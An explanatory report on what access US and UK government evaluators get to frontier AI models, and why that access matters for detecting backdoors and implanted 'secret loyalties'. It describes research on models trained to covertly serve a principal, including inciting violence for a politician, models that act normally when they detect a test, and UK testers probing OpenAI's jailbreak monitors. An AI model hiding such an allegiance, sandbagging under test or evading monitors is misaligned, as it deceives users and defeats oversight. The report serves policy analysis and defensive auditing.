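# How much access to frontier AI models government evaluators are given

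## Levels of access to a model, and what an implanted allegiance is

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. They let some outsiders test those models, often before release. These outsiders include two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both test largely on terms the developers agree to. Under some terms, testers can only enter prompts and read the responses, while under others they can switch off the safety filters, retrain the model or look at the numbers inside it.

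How much the terms of access matter depends on what the tester wants to know. Much government testing concerns dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network. Finding out whether somebody has trained a model to serve a party its users don't know about is harder. Since 2025, CAISI's brief has included looking for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' AI systems, as Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert note in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026).

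### What is inside a model

A language model is a very long list of numbers, its weights, together with a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same until someone trains the model again. To answer a prompt, the software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a row of numbers and passes the rows through dozens of layers, each of which combines them with some of the weights. The numbers produced along the way are called activations, and they vary with the prompt even though the weights stay the same. The last layer gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Many recent models also write out lengthy working, called the chain of thought, before the answer, and users may see only a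 summary of it.

A gradient gives, for each of a model's weights, how fast a chosen measure of error would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The error might be how improbable the model made the correct next token. Training computes the gradient on a batch of examples, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. Fine-tuning is the same procedure started from a finished model, with new and usually far fewer examples. An evaluator can also take the gradient with respect to the input, which shows what changes to a prompt would push the model hardest towards a chosen output. Many of the stronger automated attacks find their prompts this way.

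### From prompts to a copy of the weights

Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, usually through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Getting this access before launch is better than waiting for the release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tester without early access has only the commercial product, where guardrails can hide what the model can do and query limits can be too tight for decent statistics. Any danger the tester finds by then is also already public. Some interfaces also allow prefilling, in which the tester writes the opening words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. This sometimes gets an answer where a plain question would be refused. Prefilling doesn't show the model's internals, and *Narrow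 Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) counts it as a black-box technique.

Grey-box access adds some extras, most commonly token probabilities. Suppose a model gives a one-word answer once in a thousand tries. A tester who can only sample needs about 3,000 tries to be 95 per cent sure of seeing it, while one who can read the probabilities sees the answer's probability, 0.001, on the first try.

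A safeguard-free variant, which developers often call "helpful-only", is a version of the model with refusals or filters reduced or removed. When the ordinary version refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether it could have given a correct explanation. Testing the variant removes most of that uncertainty.

Safeguard-free variants also don't fit neatly on a ladder of access levels. A tester who reaches one through an API still has only black-box access, because the model's internals aren't visible. The tester might have such a variant without token probabilities, or token probabilities without the variant. The variant may also have different weights from the model the public will use, which matters when testing for hidden behaviour. If the developer split it off before someone tampered with the main model, or if the variant's extra training disturbed what was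 planted, finding nothing in the variant is weak evidence that the public model is clean.

Fine-tuning access lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. They can then test whether a few hundred examples bring out abilities that safety training suppressed without removing, or behaviour that a malicious customer could restore. The developer can run the training on its own servers, so evaluators do not need direct access to the weights.

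An evaluator who can read a model's activations does not have to rely on its text at all. One standard tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The evaluator records activations while the model produces true statements and false ones, trains the classifier to tell the two sets apart, and runs it on new conversations. If the evaluator can also change activations, they can put the model into internal states that none of their prompts had reached and observe how it behaves.

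Someone who holds a model's full weights has a complete copy of the model. They can run it on their own machines for as long as they like and repeat a test a year later, without the developer seeing their queries.

### The argument against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that prompts alone make for a poor audit. At the time, as far as was publicly known, voluntary outside audits of the leading closed models had involved black-box access and a little documentation. Some in industry considered this appropriate. In 2021 Google, lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act, claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as its example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

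The paper's main argument is that a model has too many possible inputs for an auditor with black-box access to test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>50</sup> different prompts that are only ten tokens long. An auditor therefore has to guess which inputs are relevant, based on what they already suspect, and a competent attacker puts a backdoor where the auditor won't think to look. Black-box access also hides which part of a system produced a response, so an auditor may be unable to tell whether the model declined a request or a separate filter blocked it. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

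The paper reviews techniques from other work and makes an argument. It doesn't include an experiment in which auditors with more access beat auditors with less on the same model, though later work provided that kind of evidence.

Casper and colleagues distinguish true white-box access from "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any computation they like on a model's internals but cannot copy the parameters. In their table of techniques, de facto access allows everything that true white-box access allows, including gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning and the study of internal mechanisms. So for purely technical purposes a government may not need to hold the weights, provided the interface really does permit arbitrary computation. Holding a copy would give it independence from the developer, and with that some assurance that the model under test is the model it is supposed to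 be.

They also treat "outside-the-box" access as a separate category, which covers training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results. None of this is access to the model itself, so an auditor could have all the weights without knowing what the developer trained on, or read the whole training set without being allowed to run a prompt.

### Two attempts to standardise the labels

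Charnock and colleagues built on that separation in January 2026. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for developers to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term, so Charnock and colleagues tried to define it. They treat model access, model information and time separately, since a developer can provide plenty of one and little of another. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, had a week or less.

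They combine these into three levels. AL1, the lowest, is black-box access with minimal information, though they define black-box broadly enough to include model variants without safeguards, the raw chain of thought and the option to switch off filters. AL2 adds token probabilities and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. AL3 adds full activations and gradients, fine-tuning in which the evaluator also defines what counts as error, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and more than 20 days of access. In public documents, they found no case of outside evaluators getting white-box access to a closed model, and no developer that had disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires. They warn that unpublished arrangements may differ.

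In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, adopted the names AL1 to AL3 and applied them to a longer list of things a tester might access, from system prompts to hardware. Their most useful addition is the distinction between reading a model's internals and writing to them. The framework, which Google supported, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It covers third-party companies and independent researchers but not government regulators, so applying "AL2" to a government institute takes the label outside its original scope.

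The three papers don't sort the same access in the same way:

| Kind of access | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | not listed | black-box | AL2 (grey-box) |
| Token probabilities | grey-box | grey-box | AL2 (grey-box) |
| Fine-tuning on own data | white-box | grey-box | AL2 (grey-box) |
| Full activations and gradients | white-box | white-box | AL3 (white-box) |
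| Full training data | outside-the-box | separate heading, "model information" | AL3 (white-box) |

The last row causes the most trouble. If "white-box" can include the training data, a developer or institute that reports white-box access hasn't said whether anybody saw the data. It is safer to ask exactly what the tester could do.

Charnock and colleagues also say that the kinds of access don't substitute for one another. For example, they write that a backdoor is very hard to detect with black-box access, even for evaluators who have the full dataset. They offer no experiment to support this, and the claim may be too strong. Lamerton and Roger report that screening the training data did pick out their planted examples, but Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite a poisoning method that got past an AI judge even when the judge had exact details of how the attack worked.

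### Allegiance, backdoor and slant

An implanted allegiance is a disposition that someone has trained into a model to advance one party's interests without telling users or auditors. Researchers call this a "secret loyalty" and the party it serves the principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) suggests an adversary state or an executive at an AI company as possible principals. The definition requires secrecy. If a developer states in its published specification that the model should favour the developer, the loyalty is overt, and customers and regulators can object to it.

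*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, the same researchers' summary of their paper, also includes intent in its definition. It discusses xAI's model Grok 4, which in July 2025 was found to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origins. If that is right, Grok 4 had no implanted allegiance, even if its answers suggested one. Access to the model alone, even with full weights, probably could not settle whether the behavior was intended, but training records might.

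A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a backdoored coding model might write vulnerable code whenever a prompt mentions the year 2026. The attacker sets the trigger and the behaviour in advance, and the model doesn't need to represent who benefits.

Ideological slant is a consistent bias across a model's answers. Banerjee and Aarne's example is a model that favours the Chinese Communist Party because its training data were poisoned. They consider this the least worrying way to subvert a model because it is relatively easy to detect. The bias shows up repeatedly if evaluators ask enough politically sensitive questions, whereas a backdoor can stay inactive throughout the same test. They concede that people disagree about what a neutral answer would be, which makes it politically awkward for a government to judge whether a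 model is slanted.

Lamerton and Roger, for example, planted in test models an allegiance to a particular politician, called the principal. When a user holds extreme views and acting on them would help this politician, the model encourages the user to act, up to and including violence. It is trained to refuse in similar conversations that would help a different politician. Under their definition of such a "narrow" loyalty, the trained model is more likely than the original to produce output that favours the principal when an activation condition is met, and otherwise behaves like the original. The definition also requires that someone installed the loyalty before deployment, that the model does not reveal it, and that it does harm when active.

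Banerjee and Aarne use the term more strictly. A model with their "sophisticated secret loyalty" needs no trigger and schemes for its principal in all sorts of situations, which they judged to be beyond models at the time of writing. Lamerton and Roger's models would not meet that standard. Kwon and colleagues cover both kinds of loyalty by using two scales: how wide a range of circumstances triggers the behaviour, and how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do. Loyalties range from something very close to a backdoor with a beneficiary, at the narrow end of both scales, to cases where the attacker has supplied only a goal, at the wide end.

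The position on those scales changes what a search can look for. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* illustrates this with Neural Cleanse, a well-known detection method for classifiers that finds the smallest change to the inputs that would force each possible output label. A backdoor creates a shortcut, so one label needs a suspiciously small change. But a model that decides when to act by judging the situation may have no such shortcut. The searcher can instead check whether the model favours a particular party, such as a given government. A trigger could be any string, but only a limited number of states, companies and powerful individuals have the means and motive to subvert a frontier model. Checking each one still takes a lot of work, and a list of them helps much less in finding an allegiance that only a password activates.

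### Why a search differs from a capability test

A capability test measures what a model can do when pushed. The tester picks the task, supplies tools, gives hints, takes the best of fifty attempts, and uses a variant without safeguards if there is one. These steps all help, and success is usually easy to recognise, as when an exploit runs. Failure is more ambiguous because a better tester might have got further, but the tester at least knows what result to aim for.

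To find an implanted allegiance, a tester has to discover what the model does under conditions the tester does not know. If the condition appears in one of every 10,000 prompts the tester writes, and the model acts on it seven times in ten, the tester has about a 7 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in 1,000 prompts. Reaching a 95 per cent chance takes some 43,000 prompts. If the tester would never think to write a prompt that contains the condition, no number of prompts will reveal the behaviour.

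A tester can also see a biased answer without recognising the bias, because one answer that praises a company doesn't prove favouritism. To find favouritism, the tester has to ask questions that are identical except for the name and compare the answers over many runs, which requires some idea of which name to test. A capable model may also detect signs of a test and give ordinary answers until the test ends.

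Lamerton and Roger rank auditors' prior knowledge on a scale separate from access. At the lowest level, auditors know only that models can have hidden objectives. At the next, they know that the objective may be a loyalty. Above that, they know either the activation condition or the principal, and at the highest level they know both and are confirming a suspicion. A government institute testing a new commercial model, with no intelligence about who might have tampered with it, would start at one of the two lowest levels.

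This also changes how useful each level of access is. A safeguard-free variant helps a great deal with a capability test, but there is no obvious reason why it should help much with a search for an implanted loyalty, since evaluators still wouldn't know where to look once refusals were removed. Access to activations might help, if a model that favours a principal represents that principal differently from comparable parties. Kwon and colleagues think this is worth pursuing, but note that a loyalty is hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about a famous person or country, and that a narrow, trigger-like loyalty may leave only faint traces. Charnock and colleagues designed their levels for dangerous capability evaluations, so an access deal that is adequate by that standard may be a poor one for a search.

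Testing for an implanted allegiance also raises the question of whom the tester has to trust. In a capability test, the developer usually has its own reasons to want the answer. But *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, an essay on who might plant such a loyalty, names company leadership and state actors as the top suspects, because senior executives and technical leads can reach the training infrastructure and bypass monitoring. If company leaders are suspected, the people who decide what the tester may see, and which copy of the model the tester gets, work for the organisation being examined.

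## What developers give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Five developers have signed agreements that let CAISI test their models: OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Neither the government nor the companies appear to have published the agreements, and no copy has turned up through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request US federal records. Outsiders have to rely on press releases from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the developers' own documents, and what officials have told journalists anonymously.

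### The agreements of 2024 and the joint tests

The centre signed its first two agreements, memoranda of understanding with two companies, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (29 August 2024), the memoranda set up a framework for the institute to "receive access to major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to measure models' capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

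NIST did not specify the kind of access. Its wording would cover both a login to a test version of a chatbot and a copy of the model's weights. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the memoranda as not legally binding, so the institute couldn't have insisted on more access than the companies offered. A company could have withheld its next model, or offered less access to it than to the last one, without breaching a contract.

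Two joint tests with UK AISI followed before the end of the year. The first was of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* both confirm that the testing took place before release. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) includes a US evaluation of how well the model's safeguards worked. In such tests, evaluators send requests that the model should refuse and count how often it helps anyway. US AISI used a second language model to grade the answers. This kind of test requires only prompts and replies, with the safeguards switched on, so at least this part of the work on Claude needed no more than black-box access.

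The second test was of OpenAI's o1, which works through a chain of thought before it answers and was released on 5 December 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes "a limited period of pre-deployment access". In the technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI list three areas of testing: biology, cyber operations, and the development of software and AI. Each institute ran its own tests, compared methods and interpretations with the other, and shared initial findings with OpenAI before the release. All three areas concern what the model can do, so a search for an implanted allegiance would fall outside them.

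OpenAI wrote in its system card for o1 (the document a developer publishes about a model's testing and risks) that the institutes had evaluated "a version of the o1 model", but it did not include their results. Testing a late version instead of the released one usually makes little difference to a capability test, but it could invalidate a search for hidden behaviour, because a few hours of further training after the testers finish might be enough to add a narrow hidden behaviour. To rule this out, testers need some way to confirm that the released weights are the ones they examined.

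The collaboration continued after the change of administration in January 2025. That September, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reported that the centre had helped both companies find security problems in their systems, again with UK AISI. NIST referred readers to the companies' blog posts about the resulting fixes, but did not itself describe the access behind the work. The stated aim was to protect American companies from threats such as malicious hackers. Developers and the government share that aim, which makes generous access easier to agree on than it would be if the developer's own staff were under suspicion.

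### Whose backdoors the centre is supposed to look for

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that US AISI would become CAISI. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks for the new centre. One is to assess security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence arising from use of adversaries' AI systems", including possible backdoors and other covert, malicious behaviour.

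On a plain reading, this task covers only adversaries' systems. The wording of the task just before it supports that reading. Lutnick told the centre to assess the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems" in that earlier task, but named only adversaries in the one on backdoors.

The statement can also be read more widely. According to its opening, the change will help the department identify vulnerabilities and threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad". The centre is also to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, with no mention of where the systems come from. It will evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and "such as" implies that the list is not exhaustive. But nobody has yet found an allegiance in a commercial model,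 so it is hard to call one a demonstrable risk.

The readings differ in particular cases. If an executive at an American developer has a model trained to favour the executive's own interests, the task doesn't cover it, because no adversary's system or foreign influence is involved. If a foreign intelligence service slips poisoned text into an American developer's training data, that is malign foreign influence by any ordinary meaning, but the wording still doesn't seem to cover it, because it arises from the use of an American system. An American product built on a Chinese open-weight model is probably covered, since anyone using the product is also using the Chinese model.

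None of this forbids CAISI from looking for backdoors in American models. The statement is a press release that doesn't list prohibited work, and no statute defines the centre's job. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted in May 2026 that the centre lacks permanent legal standing and that bills to give it some have not passed. A director who wanted to search an American model for backdoors could probably justify it under one of the broader tasks. In practice, though, the centre is small and has to choose what its staff work on, and its instructions don't include this search.

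CAISI's listed tasks include examining Chinese AI systems, which are often the easiest to access. Some of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, and CAISI has tested several of them without needing the developers' permission. With closed American models, CAISI can see only what the developer agrees to show, and a developer negotiating the terms could fairly point out that searching for hidden allegiances isn't one of CAISI's listed tasks.

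### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware identified the earlier partners as OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that every major American frontier lab was now taking part, but Meta, which also trains large models, is not among the five.

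NIST did not publish what the renegotiation changed, but its two announcements suggest a change of purpose. In 2024 it wrote about safety research and working with the British institute, whereas in 2026 it wrote about national security and understanding "the state of international AI competition", and did not mention Britain. The agreements still cover testing before and after release, along with other research, and NIST still expected them to lead to voluntary improvements in the companies' products.

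By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST's count includes evaluations done both before and after release. NIST did not break it down by developer or by the depth of access evaluators had to the models.

NIST's announcement said that, to allow a thorough evaluation of national security risks, "developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards". It didn't name the developers, and some may have done this rarely or never. The description also covers different levels of access. A developer might turn off the external filter that blocks certain answers but leave the model's trained refusals in place, or it might supply a version trained to comply with every request. In the first case, refusals could still prevent evaluators from seeing the model's full capabilities.

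NIST did not say how the variants reached the centre. If it was through an API, CAISI still had only black-box access to them.

The agreements also "support testing in classified environments". Some questions about weapons are themselves classified, so a government tester can't type them into a company's ordinary API. The tester needs either a model running on computers approved for secret material or questions that reveal nothing classified. Running the model on such computers presumably means storing a copy of the weights there, but evaluators wouldn't necessarily be able to work on those weights. The developer or a cloud company could run the model inside the classified network and give the testers only a prompt window, as it would outside. NIST wrote only that the agreements support such testing, which doesn't establish that any developer has installed a model this way for CAISI, or that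 anybody there has read its activations.

Evaluators from across the government can take part alongside CAISI's own staff, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes to work on AI and national security. This could matter for a search, because an intelligence agency may have grounds to suspect a particular principal, while a civilian tester would have to start without any leads. In his 2025 statement, Lutnick had already told the centre to coordinate with the intelligence community. It is not public whether anyone has passed on such a suspicion.

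The two announcements of agreements cover the different kinds of access as follows:

| Kind of access | NIST, August 2024 | NIST, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Some use of models before release | documented | documented |
| Variants with safeguards reduced or removed | not mentioned | documented, "frequently" |
| Token probabilities or raw chain of thought | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Fine-tuning | not mentioned | not mentioned |
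| Activations and gradients | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Full weights | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Training data | not mentioned | not mentioned |

A "not mentioned" entry in the table is only weak evidence that a developer didn't give that access. Press releases leave out most technical detail, and a developer may have granted more than NIST described, or may have described it in its own system card. Still, all the access in the table that NIST has documented would fit within the lowest of Charnock and colleagues' three levels, AL1, which includes safeguard-free variants.

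CAISI soon took down the announcement, which is the clearest official statement of what developers give it. White House officials told CAISI to remove it while the administration completed an executive order on AI, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal for a June 2026 report, reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The Journal's account does not suggest that the announcement was wrong, and the text survives in a bulletin that NIST sent to subscribers.

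*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI also formed two partnerships in March 2026 that did not involve frontier developers. One was with OpenMined, a non-profit that works on ways to study data and models without handing them over. The other was with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing. That agreement can't by itself oblige a developer to give access to a model, but a purchasing agency could, in principle, make deeper access a condition of sale, which would give the government some leverage that CAISI's voluntary agreements lack.

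### Executive Order 14409

The day before the May announcement, news outlets reported that the administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release. Tom's Hardware connected this to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). It sets up a voluntary process for developers and states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

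The process begins with a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at cyber operations. Several departments had 60 days to develop it and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and the two sides can choose those partners together.

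The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, who receive the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The public release may come later. Thirty calendar days include 20 to 22 weekdays, so a developer that allowed the full period would about match the 20 business days that the EU's Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. But "up to 30 days" sets no minimum, so a developer that offered three days would also meet the order's terms.

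The order doesn't define "access", and its other uses of the word don't clarify it much. In an earlier section, Trump tells the Department of Homeland Security to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to access cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A rural hospital would presumably get an account or software, and certainly not the model's weights. If "access" has the same meaning throughout, the government might only be able to send prompts to a model during its 30 days of access.

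The conditions attached to the government's access, however, are weak evidence that it goes deeper than prompting. They cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and "insider-risk", the danger that someone with legitimate access steals or leaks something. These precautions would make most sense if officials could copy something valuable, such as the weights, but they would also be reasonable if officials could only prompt an unreleased model that can break into computer networks. Another condition covers "use", and a developer might rely on it to restrict the government to cyber tests. That would rule out a search for hidden behaviour even if the access were deep enough for one.

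The threshold depends only on cyber capability, so the process would exclude a model that is mediocre at hacking but widely used to draft government documents, however useful it might be to someone who wanted to influence officials. A hidden allegiance in a model that is good at hacking could do serious damage, so it would be sensible to search models above the threshold for one, but the order doesn't call for such a search.

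The order does not name CAISI. The Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work, and they consult the Commerce Department (acting through the director of NIST) among other bodies. The Wall Street Journal's sources said some officials were unhappy about this because they thought Trump was telling a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing.

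Departments had until the start of August to finish a framework that would set out the details. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that a White House official said on 3 August that they had met the deadline. The White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* then reported, from three people familiar with the discussions, that the administration did not intend to publish it and that only the companies taking part would learn the details. White House staff went through the framework at meetings with industry, including people from the chipmaker Nvidia. Axios expected it to contain the rules for government access, so it is the most likely source for how deep that access goes.

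The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the government and the participating companies agreed on fine-tuning, access to activations or custody of the weights, or only on an API key and a nondisclosure form. They also can't tell how the framework fits with the five CAISI agreements, in particular whether a developer that gives the NSA access to a covered model still owes CAISI anything under their agreement.

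### Who would use the access

Evaluators need skill and time to use deeper access, and CAISI has lost leaders quickly. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, four days after he became director. According to Tom's Hardware, the Washington Post had reported concern among White House officials about his ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, with no reason given, according to *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026). By November the centre still had no permanent head, and the head of NIST was filling in, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

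According to the same article, the centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. CAISI had completed 40-odd evaluations by May, over roughly 20 months. Even if it had spent its entire budget on them at that annual rate, each would have cost about $400,000 at most, including staff. That can pay for a decent set of automated capability tests, but studying a frontier model's internals takes specialist researchers and a lot of computing time, which CAISI would have to fund from the same budget or borrow from another agency.

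The centre also stopped publishing its model assessments in June. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to stop while the government implemented the executive order. Testing inside the government continued. OpenAI argued for a stronger CAISI with more resources, and its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, called the centre capable of sophisticated testing. In August members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped. AP found in November that the centre was still not publishing its research, so the public would probably not learn from its reports about any change since the summer in what developers allow it to do.

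That September, Trump directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Who the centre reports to affects access more than its name does. The Information reported, in a story the Singapore broadcaster CNA carried on 12 October, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leadership closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. Six months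 earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told AP that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. These accounts all rest on unnamed sources, but they are consistent with each other.

Some people AP interviewed thought that moving the centre closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The move might also improve its access to models, since developers may find it harder to refuse the White House than a small unit inside a standards agency. Critics worried that officials could alter or play down findings to suit the technology industry.

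Testing a model for an implanted allegiance raises a further worry, because the allegiance could be to a government or politician as well as to a company. A tester who reports to the White House is badly placed to investigate whether a model favours the people there. A developer in a dispute with the administration may also hesitate to let that tester see its model's internals. Anthropic renegotiated its agreement with CAISI while it was in litigation with the government. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026 for refusing to loosen its models' limits on autonomous weapons.

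## What developers give the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) doesn't report to the White House, so it could examine whether an American model secretly favours American officials without investigating its own superiors. But no British law obliges developers to give it their models, and in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had examined them.

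### The voluntary arrangements

By October 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, working both before and after release "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers", as a minister put it in a written answer republished on Parallel Parliament's page *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Anthropic also lists the institute's testing under its voluntary commitments. Google DeepMind expanded its work with the institute through a new research memorandum in December 2025. On 5 May 2026 the institute announced a collaboration with Microsoft on high-risk capabilities, safeguards and societal resilience, the same day CAISI announced its own agreement with the company. Both of the institute's announcements appear in *Updates on AISI's work*, a running list of its posts.

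Ministers have sometimes named the models the institute was given early access to and sometimes declined to. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access like that which Google DeepMind had given it for Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

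Narayan went further on 8 July 2026, when he told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that Britain was the only country outside the United States with pre-release access to closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI (transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). An MP asked whether that meant all their models or some. Narayan didn't know about the first generation, but said that the institute had evaluated "all the core frontier models" among the recent ones. He did not mention xAI or Meta. Since xAI has an agreement with CAISI, it may be giving American testers something that the British don't get, but the refusal in January leaves that uncertain.

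The MP, Charlie Maynard, also questioned the quality of the access. He said that the institute had been unable to verify the effectiveness of GPT-5.5's final configuration, and that its results on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were interim and came from a compressed testing window. Narayan disputed that the institute had been unable to evaluate the models, pointing to the results in the companies' published safety documents, and offered the committee more detail.

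Both men could be right, because the institute may have tested a model thoroughly without checking the configuration that customers received. That gap is often tolerable in a capability test, but it would be serious in a search for an implanted allegiance, for the same reason as with the unspecified "version" of o1 that the two governments tested in 2024.

Narayan called Britain's ability to get the models "very tenuous" and said it rested on "capability, not statute". He argued that the companies cooperate because the institute tests well, so anyone proposing a legal duty should first show that it would preserve the access Britain already has. He didn't rule out legislation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, drew the opposite conclusion from much the same facts in a report five days later. It credited the AI Security Institute with world-class technical capacity but objected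 to its reliance on voluntary cooperation, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

When the institute has to be useful to developers to get access, it is also harder for it to ask whether a company's own executives have tampered with a model.

The institute did not give evidence at the July hearing. The committee asked that month for a meeting, but the institute did not confirm the request until September, and the date it offered fell in a parliamentary recess. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, in the letter *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that this was not how a public institution should work with Parliament.

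### How the institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards

The best sources for details of what the testers could do are two company posts of 12 September 2025, to which NIST referred its readers. The AI Security Institute endorsed the posts and confirmed in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that both companies had given it "in-depth model access", including non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

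The work concerned the defences around a model. A commercial chatbot usually contains one model that writes the answers and others, called classifiers or monitors, that read the conversation and block or flag dangerous material. A jailbreak is a way of getting a harmful answer despite these defences. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful requests, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than one that works once.

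UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. The work continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the company gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only model variants with certain guardrails removed, and its internal policy guidance on biological misuse. It also turned off particular defences, sometimes at the testers' request, so that they could attack one component at a time, and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

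The testers could also read the chain of thought of OpenAI's safety monitors. An ordinary attacker learns only that the system blocked a message, but the testers may have been able to see which phrase triggered the block, change it and try again. OpenAI does not mention giving the institute GPT-5's own raw chain of thought, which would be more useful to someone looking for hidden motives in the model.

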